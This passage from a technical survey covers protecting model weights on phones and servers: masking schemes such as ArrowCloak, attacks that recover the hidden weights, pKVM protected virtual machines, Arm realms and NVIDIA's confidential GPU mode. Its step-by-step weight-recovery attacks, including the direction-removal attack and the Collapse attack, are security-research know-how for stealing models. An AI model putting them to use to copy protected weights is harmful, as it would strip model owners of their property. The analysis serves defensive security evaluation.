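and then shuffles the rows. The numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are different for each row, while *v* is the same for the whole layer. To remove the mask, the enclave calculates the product of *v* and *x* once, subtracts *q*ᵢ times that product from each output and divides by *p*ᵢ. For BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, this is 0.20% of the arithmetic needed to run the linear layers in the enclave. ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than an attack with no access to the weights.

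### How the masks failed

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the shared direction. Their attack has four steps:

1. Find *v*. Every row contains some multiple of it, so the rows vary far more along *v* than along any other direction. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition found it to within 0.032 degrees in the layers they measured.
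2. Remove the part of each row that lies along *v*, from both the disguised and public weights.
3. Match the remaining directions, using each public row exactly once.
4. Estimate *p*ᵢ and the multiple of *v* for each row, and undo them.

The attack never queries the protected model and needs no training data. It put 99.92% to 100% of the rows in the right place across six combinations of model and task, including image generators. For the three classifiers, the recovered copy gave the same answer as the original on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack on BERT-base took 11.5 seconds.

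ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is extremely difficult. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to look like that problem, which does not prove that the equations are hard to solve.

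Using more secret directions makes the copy worse but quickly becomes expensive. In tests with BERT-base on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, the results were:

| Number of secret directions | Copy's agreement with the original | Enclave's arithmetic for removing the mask, compared with running the linear layers itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
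| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy performs no better than chance, but sending the work to the accelerator no longer reduces the arithmetic the enclave has to do. The attack still put 99.98% of the rows in the right place.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the problem is more general. They found that the disguises in seven published schemes are all combinations of four operations: shuffling, scaling, adding a low-rank mask and changing a small number of weights. With rows as above, any combination has the form

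*W*′ = *PD*(*W* + *S* + *L*)

where *S* contains the few changed weights and *L* is the low-rank mask.

Some schemes regularly replace the mask on the weights so that an attacker cannot study it for long. The Collapse attack exploits this by comparing several masked copies of the same weights. Suppose each mask uses two secret directions. The attacker takes 32 rows from one copy and 32 from another and counts the independent directions they contain. If both sets come from the same original rows, the count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. Each row that doesn't match adds one more. The attacker swaps rows until the count falls to 36, identifies the pairs and extends the matching to the rest of the layer. Four aligned copies are enough to calculate the masks and subtract them. The attacker then removes the scaling and the few changed weights by comparing the result with the public model and doing some training.

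Zhou and colleagues tested five of the schemes' disguises on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights:

| Disguise | Copy's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No disguise | 91.1% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| No access to the weights | 62.5% |

Training a copy directly from the disguised weights gave only about 40%, worse than ignoring them, which may be why simple tests made the schemes look secure. The attacker had labelled data equal to at most 1% of the original training set. The researchers tested only classification, ran each test once, and applied only the disguising step of each scheme. Even so, the results are so close to those with no disguise that relying on any of the five schemes would be unwise when the public model is known.

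Two other papers report similar leaks. NNSplitter changes only a few weights, but *MirageNet* (2026) explains that normal weights form a smooth curve when sorted, so altered ones can stand out. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examined a scheme similar to TransLinkGuard that shuffles the weights and masks the data passing between layers. To save computation, the scheme makes its random masks from a fixed set of precomputed noise. An attacker can construct a filter that cancels this noise, recover how each layer was shuffled and eventually obtain all the weights. Slalom's rule about using fresh random numbers therefore matters for protecting weights too.

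### Newer disguises

Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise that mixes the columns and also the rows, so that each exposed row combines at least two original ones. Collapse then did no better on average than an attack with no access to the weights. But the researchers did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop.

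*Amulet* (2025) makes the bolder claim that its exposed weights contain no information about the originals, whatever the thief knows about public models. The argument is based on what each query exposes. A convincing test would also have to cover a thief who collects many disguised copies, as in Collapse.

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for designers: schemes with strong security guarantees are slow because they exchange data with the enclave so often, and the fast ones are insecure. SLIM aims to be both fast and secure.

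### Cost, retraining and quantization

The table below compares the main schemes. The overheads come from different models and machines, so they show the kind of burden each scheme creates but can't be used to rank the schemes.

| Scheme | What stays exposed | Extra time or work | Retraining needed? | Suitable for quantized models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Readable weights of all but the last layers | Similar total time to TensorShield | No | Yes, in principle |
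| Slalom | All weights | A transfer each way for every linear layer | No | Yes, it uses integers |
| ShadowNet | All linear weights, disguised | 150–160% more time on a HiKey 960 | No | No |
| TEESlice | Public weights only | 1.4 to 12 times the unprotected time on a desktop | Yes | In principle; it rounds data to 8 bits |
| TensorShield | Many readable private weights | On average under a quarter of the time of a full enclave | No | Difficult for disguised tensors |
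| TSQP | All linear weights, disguised | One division per output number | Yes | Yes |
| LoRO | All linear weights, masked | 1.49 times the unprotected time | No | Difficult |
| ArrowCloak | All linear weights, masked | Enclave does 0.2% of the linear arithmetic for BERT-base | No | Difficult |

Counting only arithmetic can underestimate how long a scheme takes to run. Zhou and colleagues timed ArrowCloak on one block of BERT-base, using a Python prototype with the enclave and GPU as separate programs. The block took 923 milliseconds, including 6 for the GPU's calculations, 390 for moving data and 461 for recovering the correct results. A polished version would be much faster, but the data would still have to cross between the worlds at every layer. A language model repeats these transfers for each token it generates.

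Language models usually need quantization to fit in a phone's memory, but quantization is hard to combine with masking. Once the enclave adds a mask to a quantized weight, the result may no longer fit in the same few bits. The accelerator must then either use larger numbers, which take up the memory that quantization was meant to save, or round them, which introduces errors the enclave cannot fully correct. *TZ-LLM* reports that disguising schemes were generally incompatible with quantization until TSQP (2025), which trains the model with quantization in mind. However, TSQP disguises the weights with a form of scaling, which leaves the directions of the rows unchanged.

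## Protected virtual machines and Arm realms

Most designs that split a model do so because the secure world usually has little memory and no accelerator. A virtual machine in the normal world can use any free memory on the phone and run the ordinary Linux drivers that accelerators need. It also keeps third-party code out of the secure world. But an ordinary virtual machine is not protected from its host operating system.

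A protected virtual machine runs under a small trusted hypervisor that hides the machine's memory from the main operating system. Android's reference version uses protected KVM (pKVM), an extension of the KVM hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. pKVM is part of the Android Virtualization Framework (AVF), which also includes the software that starts these machines and connects them to apps.

### How protected KVM hides memory

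Ordinary KVM uses stage-2 translation while a virtual machine runs but turns it off when the host's kernel runs, so the host can read every page of every virtual machine. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* explains that pKVM keeps stage-2 translation on for Android's kernel too and puts the hypervisor in charge of the translation tables.

The pKVM hypervisor and the kernel come in the same file. When the phone starts, the bootloader checks the file and starts the kernel at EL2. The kernel sets up pKVM there and then lowers itself to EL1, before it loads most device drivers or any apps. From then on, pKVM treats the kernel as untrusted. The protection depends on the bootloader's check, because a phone's owner who could start a modified kernel could also replace the hypervisor.

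pKVM keeps a record of who owns each page of memory. If a virtual machine holds decrypted weights in physical page 700, the page's history is as follows:

1. When the phone starts, Android owns all memory except the hypervisor's.
2. To create the virtual machine, Android donates some pages to it, including page 700.
3. pKVM records the new owner and blocks page 700 in Android's stage-2 table.
4. If Android's kernel tries to read the page, the processor reports an error, which can crash an app or the kernel itself.
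5. When the virtual machine stops, pKVM erases the page and returns it to Android.

The donated pages can come from anywhere in memory because the virtual machine's stage-2 table makes them look contiguous. Android therefore doesn't have to move other programs' pages out of the way, which takes seconds with TZ-LLM.

TZ-LLM rejects stage-2 protection because it slowed ordinary apps. pKVM reduces this slowdown by giving Android a stage-2 table that maps each address to itself. One entry can cover a large block of memory, so the processor has fewer entries to look up.

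Android still decides when a virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets. If the phone runs short of memory, Android may shut down the program that manages the virtual machine, which also stops the virtual machine. This doesn't reveal the model's weights, but it could often interrupt a language model that takes up several gigabytes.

### Other routes to the memory

pKVM also requires an IOMMU for every device that can read memory directly. The hypervisor controls which pages each device can reach. Android continues to handle routine work such as the IOMMU's power supply, which keeps that code out of the hypervisor.

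A compromised Android could also try to use the secure world as an intermediary. Secure-world software can read normal-world memory, and requests to it may include a buffer's address. Android could give a trusted application the address of page 700 and ask it to process the contents. To prevent this, pKVM intercepts all of Android's calls to the secure monitor. If a call uses Arm's standard format for sharing memory, pKVM checks that Android has the right to share the pages. It forwards calls it doesn't recognise and relies on the secure firmware to handle them safely.

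The virtual machine must share some memory with Android to receive questions and return answers. It sets aside a fixed region and copies data in and out of it, instead of sharing whole pages that might also contain secrets.

### Why this is safer for the phone maker

An attacker who uses a program in the secure world to take over the secure operating system can reach the rest of the phone. But a program in a protected virtual machine runs in the normal world at EL0 and EL1, and the hypervisor's tables limit it to its own memory and whatever the host shares with it. It also can't call TrustZone directly. So an attacker who exploits a bug in a model vendor's inference engine gets the vendor's model but not the phone's payment keys. SANCTUARY offered a similar separation, but each of its enclaves needed its own processor core.

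The model's owner still has to trust the secure world, because its privileged software can read even the hypervisor's memory. The owner must also trust the hypervisor, although it is fairly small. Google (2023) described its code as about 50 times smaller than the Linux kernel's, and Moon and colleagues counted about 12,000 lines in the version they used.

pKVM has a security certification called SESIP Level 5. According to SecurityWeek, this means that evaluators judged it able to resist skilled, well-funded attackers, even ones with inside knowledge. However, Moon and colleagues describe pKVM's protection as covering software attacks only, which leaves out an attacker who tampers with the hardware.

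### Keeping secrets between uses

A virtual machine needs a way to store a model so that it doesn't have to download it each time. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API* describes a 32-byte secret that is unique to each virtual machine and unavailable to Android. In Android 14, the phone calculates this secret from a random value specific to the device, the system image, a random value for that virtual machine, the virtual machine's important settings, and all the code it runs. The program inside the virtual machine can derive encryption keys from the secret.

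An attacker who starts an altered copy of the virtual machine gets a different secret and can't decrypt the stored model. But an ordinary app update also changes the code and therefore the secret. The app must then delete the old virtual machine and create a new one, which would have to obtain the model again. This could be inconvenient if the model is several gigabytes.

As with OP-TEE's sealed files, an attacker who controls Android can delete the encrypted data or restore an earlier version, but can't read it.

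### Which phones have it

Android 13 introduced the framework. Android Authority's *Android 15's virtual machine mandate is aimed at improving security* (2024) reported that many Android devices had it by November 2024, but no Samsung device did. Google was making it compulsory for new chipsets launching with Android 15. Slashdot's *Android 15's Virtual Machine Mandate is Aimed at Improving Security* named Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 among the chips affected. Because the rule applies to new chipsets, an older phone doesn't necessarily gain the framework by updating to Android 15.

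A phone can support the framework without supporting protected virtual machines. Android's programming interface lets an app check whether a phone can run protected virtual machines, unprotected ones or both. Chip makers can also supply their own hypervisors, such as Qualcomm's Gunyah, which can replace pKVM. A vendor would have to decide whether to trust each hypervisor.

Google has said it will require phone makers to use isolation as strong as pKVM's certified level for various security operations. That should make protected virtual machines more common, but it doesn't require phone makers to open them to other companies.

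### Which apps may use it

Apps from an app store can't create these virtual machines because the programming interface requires a permission that Android doesn't grant to third-party apps. At first, Android granted it only to apps signed with the phone's platform key. The code change that set this rule, Android Open Source Project's *Restrict MANAGE_VIRTUAL_MACHINE to platform signed apps*, noted that Google might loosen it later. Android 14 extended the permission to privileged apps, a class of system app, and Android 15 extended it to all preinstalled apps.

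Developers can grant the permission to their own app by connecting a test phone to a computer and typing a command. This is useful for experiments, but a company could hardly ask its customers to do it.

A model vendor therefore needs a phone maker to preinstall its app or build its model into a preinstalled app. This still takes a commercial agreement, but it requires less of the phone maker than signing a trusted application. The restriction on other apps is a policy, so Google could probably relax it with a software update on phones that already have the hypervisor, whereas SANCTUARY would have needed different hardware on many phones.

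pKVM normally assigns every hardware device to Android, so a model in a standard protected virtual machine has to run on the main processor.

### Giving an enclave the NPU

ASGARD, a research system from Yonsei University, extends pKVM to give a protected virtual machine sole use of the NPU. Moon and colleagues built it on a board with a Rockchip RK3588S chip running Android 13. They didn't change the secure monitor or the chip maker's NPU software, much of which is closed source.

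The enclave starts only on a genuine device whose locked bootloader rejects modified kernels, and only if the model's owner has signed the enclave's software. It then attests to the owner's server, receives the model and seals it for later use.

The NPU changes hands in these steps:

1. While the phone starts, and before an attacker can interfere, the hypervisor takes ownership of the IOMMUs' controls and tables and of the NPU's reset control. It never gives these up.
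2. When Android starts the enclave, the hypervisor prepares a table that would let the NPU reach the enclave's memory, but leaves it inactive.
3. The enclave asks for the NPU. The hypervisor checks that the enclave is entitled to it and that no other enclave has it.
4. The hypervisor removes the NPU's control registers from Android's stage-2 table and adds them to the enclave's. It activates the prepared IOMMU table and redirects the NPU's interrupts.
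5. It resets the NPU, so that nothing remains from the previous user.
6. The enclave runs its model with the ordinary NPU driver.
7. When the enclave releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes its access and resets the NPU again before Android uses it.

Only the NPU's own IOMMU has entries for the enclave's memory. A camera or storage controller under Android's control therefore can't copy the weights.

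Android can take the NPU back at any time, even while a model is running. The hypervisor then switches the NPU safely back to Android and erases any reclaimed memory before Android can read it. The enclave's driver detects that the NPU has stopped responding, and the enclave ends the computation.

### Controlling the IOMMU with little code

An IOMMU driver in the hypervisor adds to the code that the model's owner must trust. Moon and colleagues kept this addition small by leaving power and clock management in Android, which saved about 13,000 lines. They added about 2,000 lines for the driver and 200 for assigning the NPU.

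This would be unsafe if Android could switch off the IOMMU while the NPU kept running, because the NPU could then read memory without checks. On the RK3588S, each device shares its power and clock with its IOMMU, so switching off one also switches off the other. The shortcut might not be safe on a different chip.

The enclave also gives the NPU access to all of the enclave's memory at once. Many systems let a virtual machine grant and revoke access to individual buffers, but this requires extra hypervisor calls, which an attacker might exploit. The finer control would add little here, since the enclave already trusts the NPU with its model.

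### Resetting the NPU

Intermediate results or weights could remain inside the NPU after the enclave finishes. Ideally, a reset would clear all of the NPU's registers and memory and reload its internal software from a trusted copy. The Rockchip NPU can't reload its software this way. ASGARD uses the NPU's reset control to clear the registers, and turns off the NPU's optional internal memory so that no weights can remain there.

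This is adequate against an attacker who can read only what software can normally read. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that other traces might persist in the circuits, but their threat model excludes attacks that measure them. Another manufacturer's NPU would need a separate assessment, because a reset that left some of its memory intact could expose the model.

### Interrupts and exits

NPUs don't support every operation a model may use. When the Rockchip NPU reaches one it can't do, it sends an interrupt so that the main processor can take over. In ASGARD, this interrupt goes first to Android, which passes it to the enclave. After the enclave acknowledges it, the processor switches back to Android and then to the enclave again before the NPU driver can continue. Delivering an interrupt this way took 3.7 times as long as delivering it to an unprotected driver.

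ASGARD reorders the model's operations to reduce the number of exits, which are switches from the enclave to Android. It runs supported operations on the NPU until only unsupported ones are ready, then runs all of those together on the main processor, and repeats.

Suppose a model has two parallel branches, each with some NPU operations followed by one operation the NPU doesn't support. The usual method finishes the first branch before starting the second, so the NPU hands over to the main processor twice. ASGARD runs the NPU operations of both branches first, then both unsupported operations, which requires only one handover. This reordering helps only models with parallel branches, and it doesn't change the results because neither branch depends on the other.

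Because Android controls interrupts, it could also send a false one to make the enclave continue before the NPU has finished. If an attacker could make the unfinished result a list of ones, the next layer might multiply its weights by one and pass them on unchanged. Moon and colleagues think that stealing a whole model this way would be difficult, because the values would have to survive many later layers. They suggest that the hypervisor could check whether each interrupt is genuine, but ASGARD doesn't do this.

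### ASGARD's size and speed

A virtual machine needs its own operating system, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. The researchers started with the kernel of Microdroid, Google's small version of Android for virtual machines, and disabled 471 of its 915 options. They also removed nearly all the utility programs. These changes cut the image, which doesn't include the model, from about 28 megabytes to 17.439. The kernel takes up 7.9 megabytes, and the inference engine and its part of the NPU driver take up 5.6.

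This is much larger than the secure operating systems on some older phones, which Moon and colleagues put at 1.5 megabytes for the Pixel XL and 0.21 megabytes for the Samsung Galaxy S7. The image is larger because it uses the chip maker's existing NPU software. A flaw in the image could expose this enclave's model, but not other enclaves or Android.

The speed tests covered six small models: two for image classification, two for object detection and two for text processing. Each enclave had 512 megabytes of memory and one virtual processor.

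| Model | Exits, usual order | Exits, new order | Extra time, usual order | Extra time, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | No change |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

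In the best case, SSD-MobileNetV1 ran 1.36% faster with ASGARD's protection than without it. The speedup came from the new order of operations, which would probably make an unprotected model faster too, so the comparison makes ASGARD look slightly better than it is.

A separate test of MobileNetV1 included the time to hand over the NPU. ASGARD took 2.01% longer than the unprotected version and was more than four times as fast as an imitation of ShadowNet. The handover took well under 0.1 milliseconds.

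These results are good evidence that a virtual machine can protect a small model with little delay, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for a large language model. The text models processed only 16 tokens, and the decoder produced one piece of output. Even the smallest language model in TZ-LLM's tests would not fit in 512 megabytes. ASGARD also locks all the enclave's memory in place when it starts, so an 8-gigabyte model would occupy that much of the phone's memory from then on.

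ASGARD runs the model outside the secure world, but a phone maker would still have to install ASGARD's changes to the hypervisor. pKVM gives phone makers a standard way to add some of this code, through modules for a particular chip's hardware, such as its IOMMU. The app would need an Android permission to create the virtual machine. Android defines a separate permission for virtual machines with a custom kernel, like ASGARD's, and withholds it from third-party apps.

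### How realms work

A protected virtual machine depends on a hypervisor in the normal world, and the secure world can read the virtual machine's memory. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of extensions to the Armv9-A design, removes both weaknesses with new hardware and lets a phone create isolated virtual machines called realms.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, describe the arrangement. A chip with CCA has four worlds instead of two. The realm world runs realms, and the root world runs the secure monitor, which was previously part of the secure world. The chip keeps a table that records which world owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and checks it whenever software tries to use the page:

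| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The normal-world hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time. To give page 700 to a realm, it first requests that the page become realm memory. The monitor changes the page's entry in the ownership table, after which the chip prevents Android and the hypervisor from reading the page. The hypervisor then asks the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware in the realm world, to add the page to the realm's memory. Before adding the page, the RMM checks that it is now in the realm world and that no other realm is using it.

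The ownership table separates worlds from each other, but all realms belong to the same world. The RMM controls the realms' stage-2 tables to keep one realm from reading another's memory. A flaw in the RMM could therefore expose every realm on the phone.

Unlike TrustZone's memory controllers, CCA can change the owner of a single page while the phone is running. A realm can therefore be as large as the phone's memory allows, and the normal world can use the memory again after the realm closes. CCA also has built-in attestation, which TrustZone lacks. The RMM measures the realm's settings and initial contents, and the device signs a statement that includes this measurement.

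The following table compares the three methods from the point of view of a model's owner.

| | TrustZone | Protected KVM | Realm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hides the weights from Android | Memory controller | Hypervisor's stage-2 tables | Hardware check of each page's owner |
| Can the normal-world hypervisor read them? | No | Yes | No |
| Can privileged secure-world software read them? | Yes | Yes | No |
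| What separates one enclave from another | Secure operating system | Hypervisor | RMM |
| Usual memory limit | Small reserved region | Phone's free memory | Phone's free memory |

Realms and Android's protected virtual machines could eventually work together. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* defines a protected virtual machine as one that can run in either the normal world or the realm world. An app might then use the same programming interface on phones with or without realms and get stronger isolation on those that have them. Islet, a separate project, provides a framework for connecting Android services to realms, including attestation and encrypted storage.

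### GuaranTEE

*GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to protect a model with a realm. The system, GuaranTEE, involves a model provider, a user's device, and a third party that checks and publishes the realm's software. The user can inspect this software because it contains no model.

The process works as follows:

1. An app downloads the published software, which includes a small Linux system and an inference engine.
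2. The hypervisor provides memory for a realm, and the RMM copies the software in and measures it.
3. The hypervisor activates the realm. After this, it can no longer ask the RMM to add content of its own.
4. The realm attests itself to the model provider, receives the model and tells the app that it is ready.

The provider can later send a new version of the model in the same way.

Researchers ran a TensorFlow Lite image-recognition model in Arm's simulator because no chips with CCA were available. The model required 1.7 times as many instructions in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. This suggests that realms add noticeable work, at least for a small model running without an accelerator. The slowdown on a phone could differ from 1.7 times, because some instructions take much longer than others and the simulator doesn't reproduce the timing of a real chip.

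Siby and colleagues also expected CCA to solve the problem of access, writing that developers could easily put apps in realms without business relationships with vendors. The hardware makes this possible because an outside company's code in a realm gets no power over the secure world. But the normal-world hypervisor creates realms, and Android controls which apps can request them. If Android offers realms through its existing programming interface, the current restriction to preinstalled apps would presumably apply to realms too.

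### Sharing a model between realms

Two apps in different realms would normally need separate copies of the same language model, because realms cannot read each other's protected memory. Two copies might not fit on a phone with 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory. CAEC changes the RMM so that realms can share protected memory after checking each other's attestations. Like Android's own framework and the Aster system, it assumes that outside companies will run services on the device that contain their own secrets.

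In tests on prototypes of CCA, sharing a language model between two realms cut total memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%. Sending data between realms took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting it and passing it through memory that the hypervisor could read. The change needed no new hardware and made the firmware about 4% to 6% larger.

Sharing weakens the model owner's protection, because every realm that uses the shared memory can read the weights. The owner has to examine the software in each of these realms, including those that belong to other companies. The model could instead stay in one realm and receive queries from the others, which would also avoid a second copy. CAEC could speed up those exchanges without revealing the weights.

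### Whether phones support realms

None of this research ran on a phone with realms. Moon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no real hardware with CCA was available, and gave this as a reason for building ASGARD on older chips. Abdollahi and colleagues later wrote that they expected manufacturers to deploy CCA in servers and personal devices.

It is unclear whether any phone now on sale supports realms, so a vendor planning a product for today's phones can't count on them. To support realms, a phone needs an Armv9 processor with the optional CCA extensions, and its maker has to supply the monitor, the RMM and a compatible hypervisor. Adding a GPU or NPU to a realm requires work beyond protecting the main processor's memory.

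### AISeal

On 7 October 2026, Google announced its own use of protected virtual machines for AI. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced Android on-device AI seal (AISeal), which uses pKVM to create a shared "vault" for personal data and the AI services that need it.

Assistants are more useful when they can combine information from a person's email, messages, calendar and apps, but a database with all of this is an attractive target. AISeal puts the database in a protected virtual machine, so that an attacker who takes over Android still can't read it. Google's example uses its AppSearch software for the database, but phone makers can use their own.

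The design could also host assistants and the models they use. If someone asks for a summary of their day, an assistant in the vault could search the calendar, run a model on the results and send only the summary to Android. The announcement describes the model support as a future integration with AICore, the system service that runs Gemini Nano. Running the model at full speed in the vault would require giving the virtual machine access to an accelerator, as ASGARD does.

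AISeal's stated purpose is to protect the user's data. Protecting a company's weights is a different task because the user may be the person trying to copy them. The same hypervisor can help with both, but protecting weights also requires attestation to the model's owner and a way for that owner to load a model into the enclave.

If AICore's models move into the vault, Google's weights could become harder to copy as a side effect. Third-party developers' own weights would be no better protected unless Google also let them supply a model. The announcement calls AISeal open and says several services can share it, but it does not describe a way for ordinary app developers to bring in secret models.

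Sharing one virtual machine between services saves memory and battery power. pKVM isolates virtual machines from each other but doesn't separate programs running inside the same one, so AISeal relies on internal access controls to do this. A vendor that put its model in the vault would have to trust those controls and the software that enforces them, much as a trusted application has to trust the secure operating system. A separate virtual machine would give the vendor stronger isolation but use more memory.

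## GPU enclaves in data centres

ASGARD and TZ-LLM let an enclave use an ordinary accelerator. For data centres, NVIDIA has built enclave features into the GPU itself, starting in 2022 with the Hopper-generation H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes NVIDIA's design as the only accelerator enclave then entering large-scale use.

A company that runs its model on a rented server has to consider that the cloud operator could steal it, because the operator controls the host operating system and the hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP address this with confidential virtual machines. The host cannot read their memory, much as Android cannot read a realm's, and the processor also encrypts it. But most of a language model's computation runs on the GPU, a separate device that this protection does not cover.

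### From Graviton to Hopper

To join the enclave, a GPU must prove that it is genuine and exchange only protected data with the main processor. It must also block the host from accessing its memory and its command queues (the lists of jobs waiting to run). An attacker who could write to those queues might make the GPU copy the weights to a place where the attacker could read them.

Graviton (2018), an early design for GPU enclaves, proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, the part that accepts jobs from the driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but it did not protect that connection or the GPU's memory from an attacker with physical access. Other researchers avoided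 hardware changes by checking GPU programs in software.

NVIDIA was able to change its own chips to support enclaves, but it has published little about how the design works. Gu and colleagues therefore reconstructed much of it by modifying the open-source parts of the driver and recording what passed between the driver and an H100 GPU.

### Identity and isolation

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A GPU with different firmware would derive a different key.

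A firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's 16-megabyte register window. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error code. Turning the mode on reduced these to 1,042 positions, while 99.78% of the window returned zero. NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the 1,042 that remained readable were harmless.

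### One job from start to finish

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a confidential virtual machine uses a GPU. Combined with the findings of Gu and colleagues, a job goes as follows:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU starts its signed firmware and raises the firewall.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and directions of travel.
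3. The virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates and attestation report. It checks the certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks NVIDIA whether any have been revoked. It then compares the report's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.
4. If everything matches, the virtual machine encrypts the model's weights and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
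5. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its protected memory.
6. The user's prompt takes the same route, and the GPU runs the model on the decrypted data. Its computing units can use only protected memory, so they cannot write the weights anywhere else.
7. The GPU encrypts the answer with a key for outgoing data and puts it in a staging buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the user over an encrypted connection.
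8. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU erases its memory and session keys.

The staging buffer is necessary because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Each message has an authentication tag that reveals any change. Its encryption also depends on a counter that both sides keep. If the host records a message and sends it again later, the receiver's counter will have advanced, so the check fails.

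Gu and colleagues looked for data that escaped this protection. The commands sent to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but their headers were not. A malicious host could watch these headers and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. It could also roughly estimate the size of a transfer from how long it took. Neither leak exposes the weights directly. The researchers checked the path that carries the weights less thoroughly because the relevant NVIDIA software is closed source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

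### Changes since the H100

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. With Hopper, NVIDIA allows one virtual machine to use eight GPUs but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, which Hopper does not. Reading a Hopper GPU's memory directly would still be difficult, because the memory is inside the same package as the processor.

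Blackwell can also avoid the staging buffer if the main processor supports the same standards. The hardware then encrypts the link, and the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly. Software support has come more slowly. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used staging buffers on both generations, and the first supporting changes reached Linux in February 2026.

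### How much speed confidential mode costs

Protection reduces performance only slightly when the software is well configured. On an H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that language models produced 4–8% fewer tokens per second, and that the loss shrank with larger batches (groups of requests processed together) and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported a fairly stable loss, but the larger model it tested could reach full capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

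The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test on the same server with confidential mode on and off:

| Job on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software, Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2% across ten input and output lengths; 6.5% at worst |
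| Four GPUs, patched software, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched software, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, training a model | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they published the unfavourable results and the settings that produced them. They did not measure attestation or virtual machine startup times.

### What causes the slowdown

The GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. The main processor, however, has to submit each piece of work through an encrypted channel. This raised the cost of one submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, a difference of about 12.25. In one test, the serving software made about 185 submissions for each step of generating text, so the expected delay per step was

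185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

Protection added a measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. With eight requests in the batch, this cut throughput by a third. A larger batch takes longer to compute but needs about the same number of submissions, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

Software can also record a sequence of operations in advance as an NVIDIA CUDA graph and submit them all at once. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted the operations separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as one graph.

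The 34–39% loss also came from delays in copying tokens off the GPU. Serving software normally copies each new token to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software had to wait for the encrypted copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of this loss.

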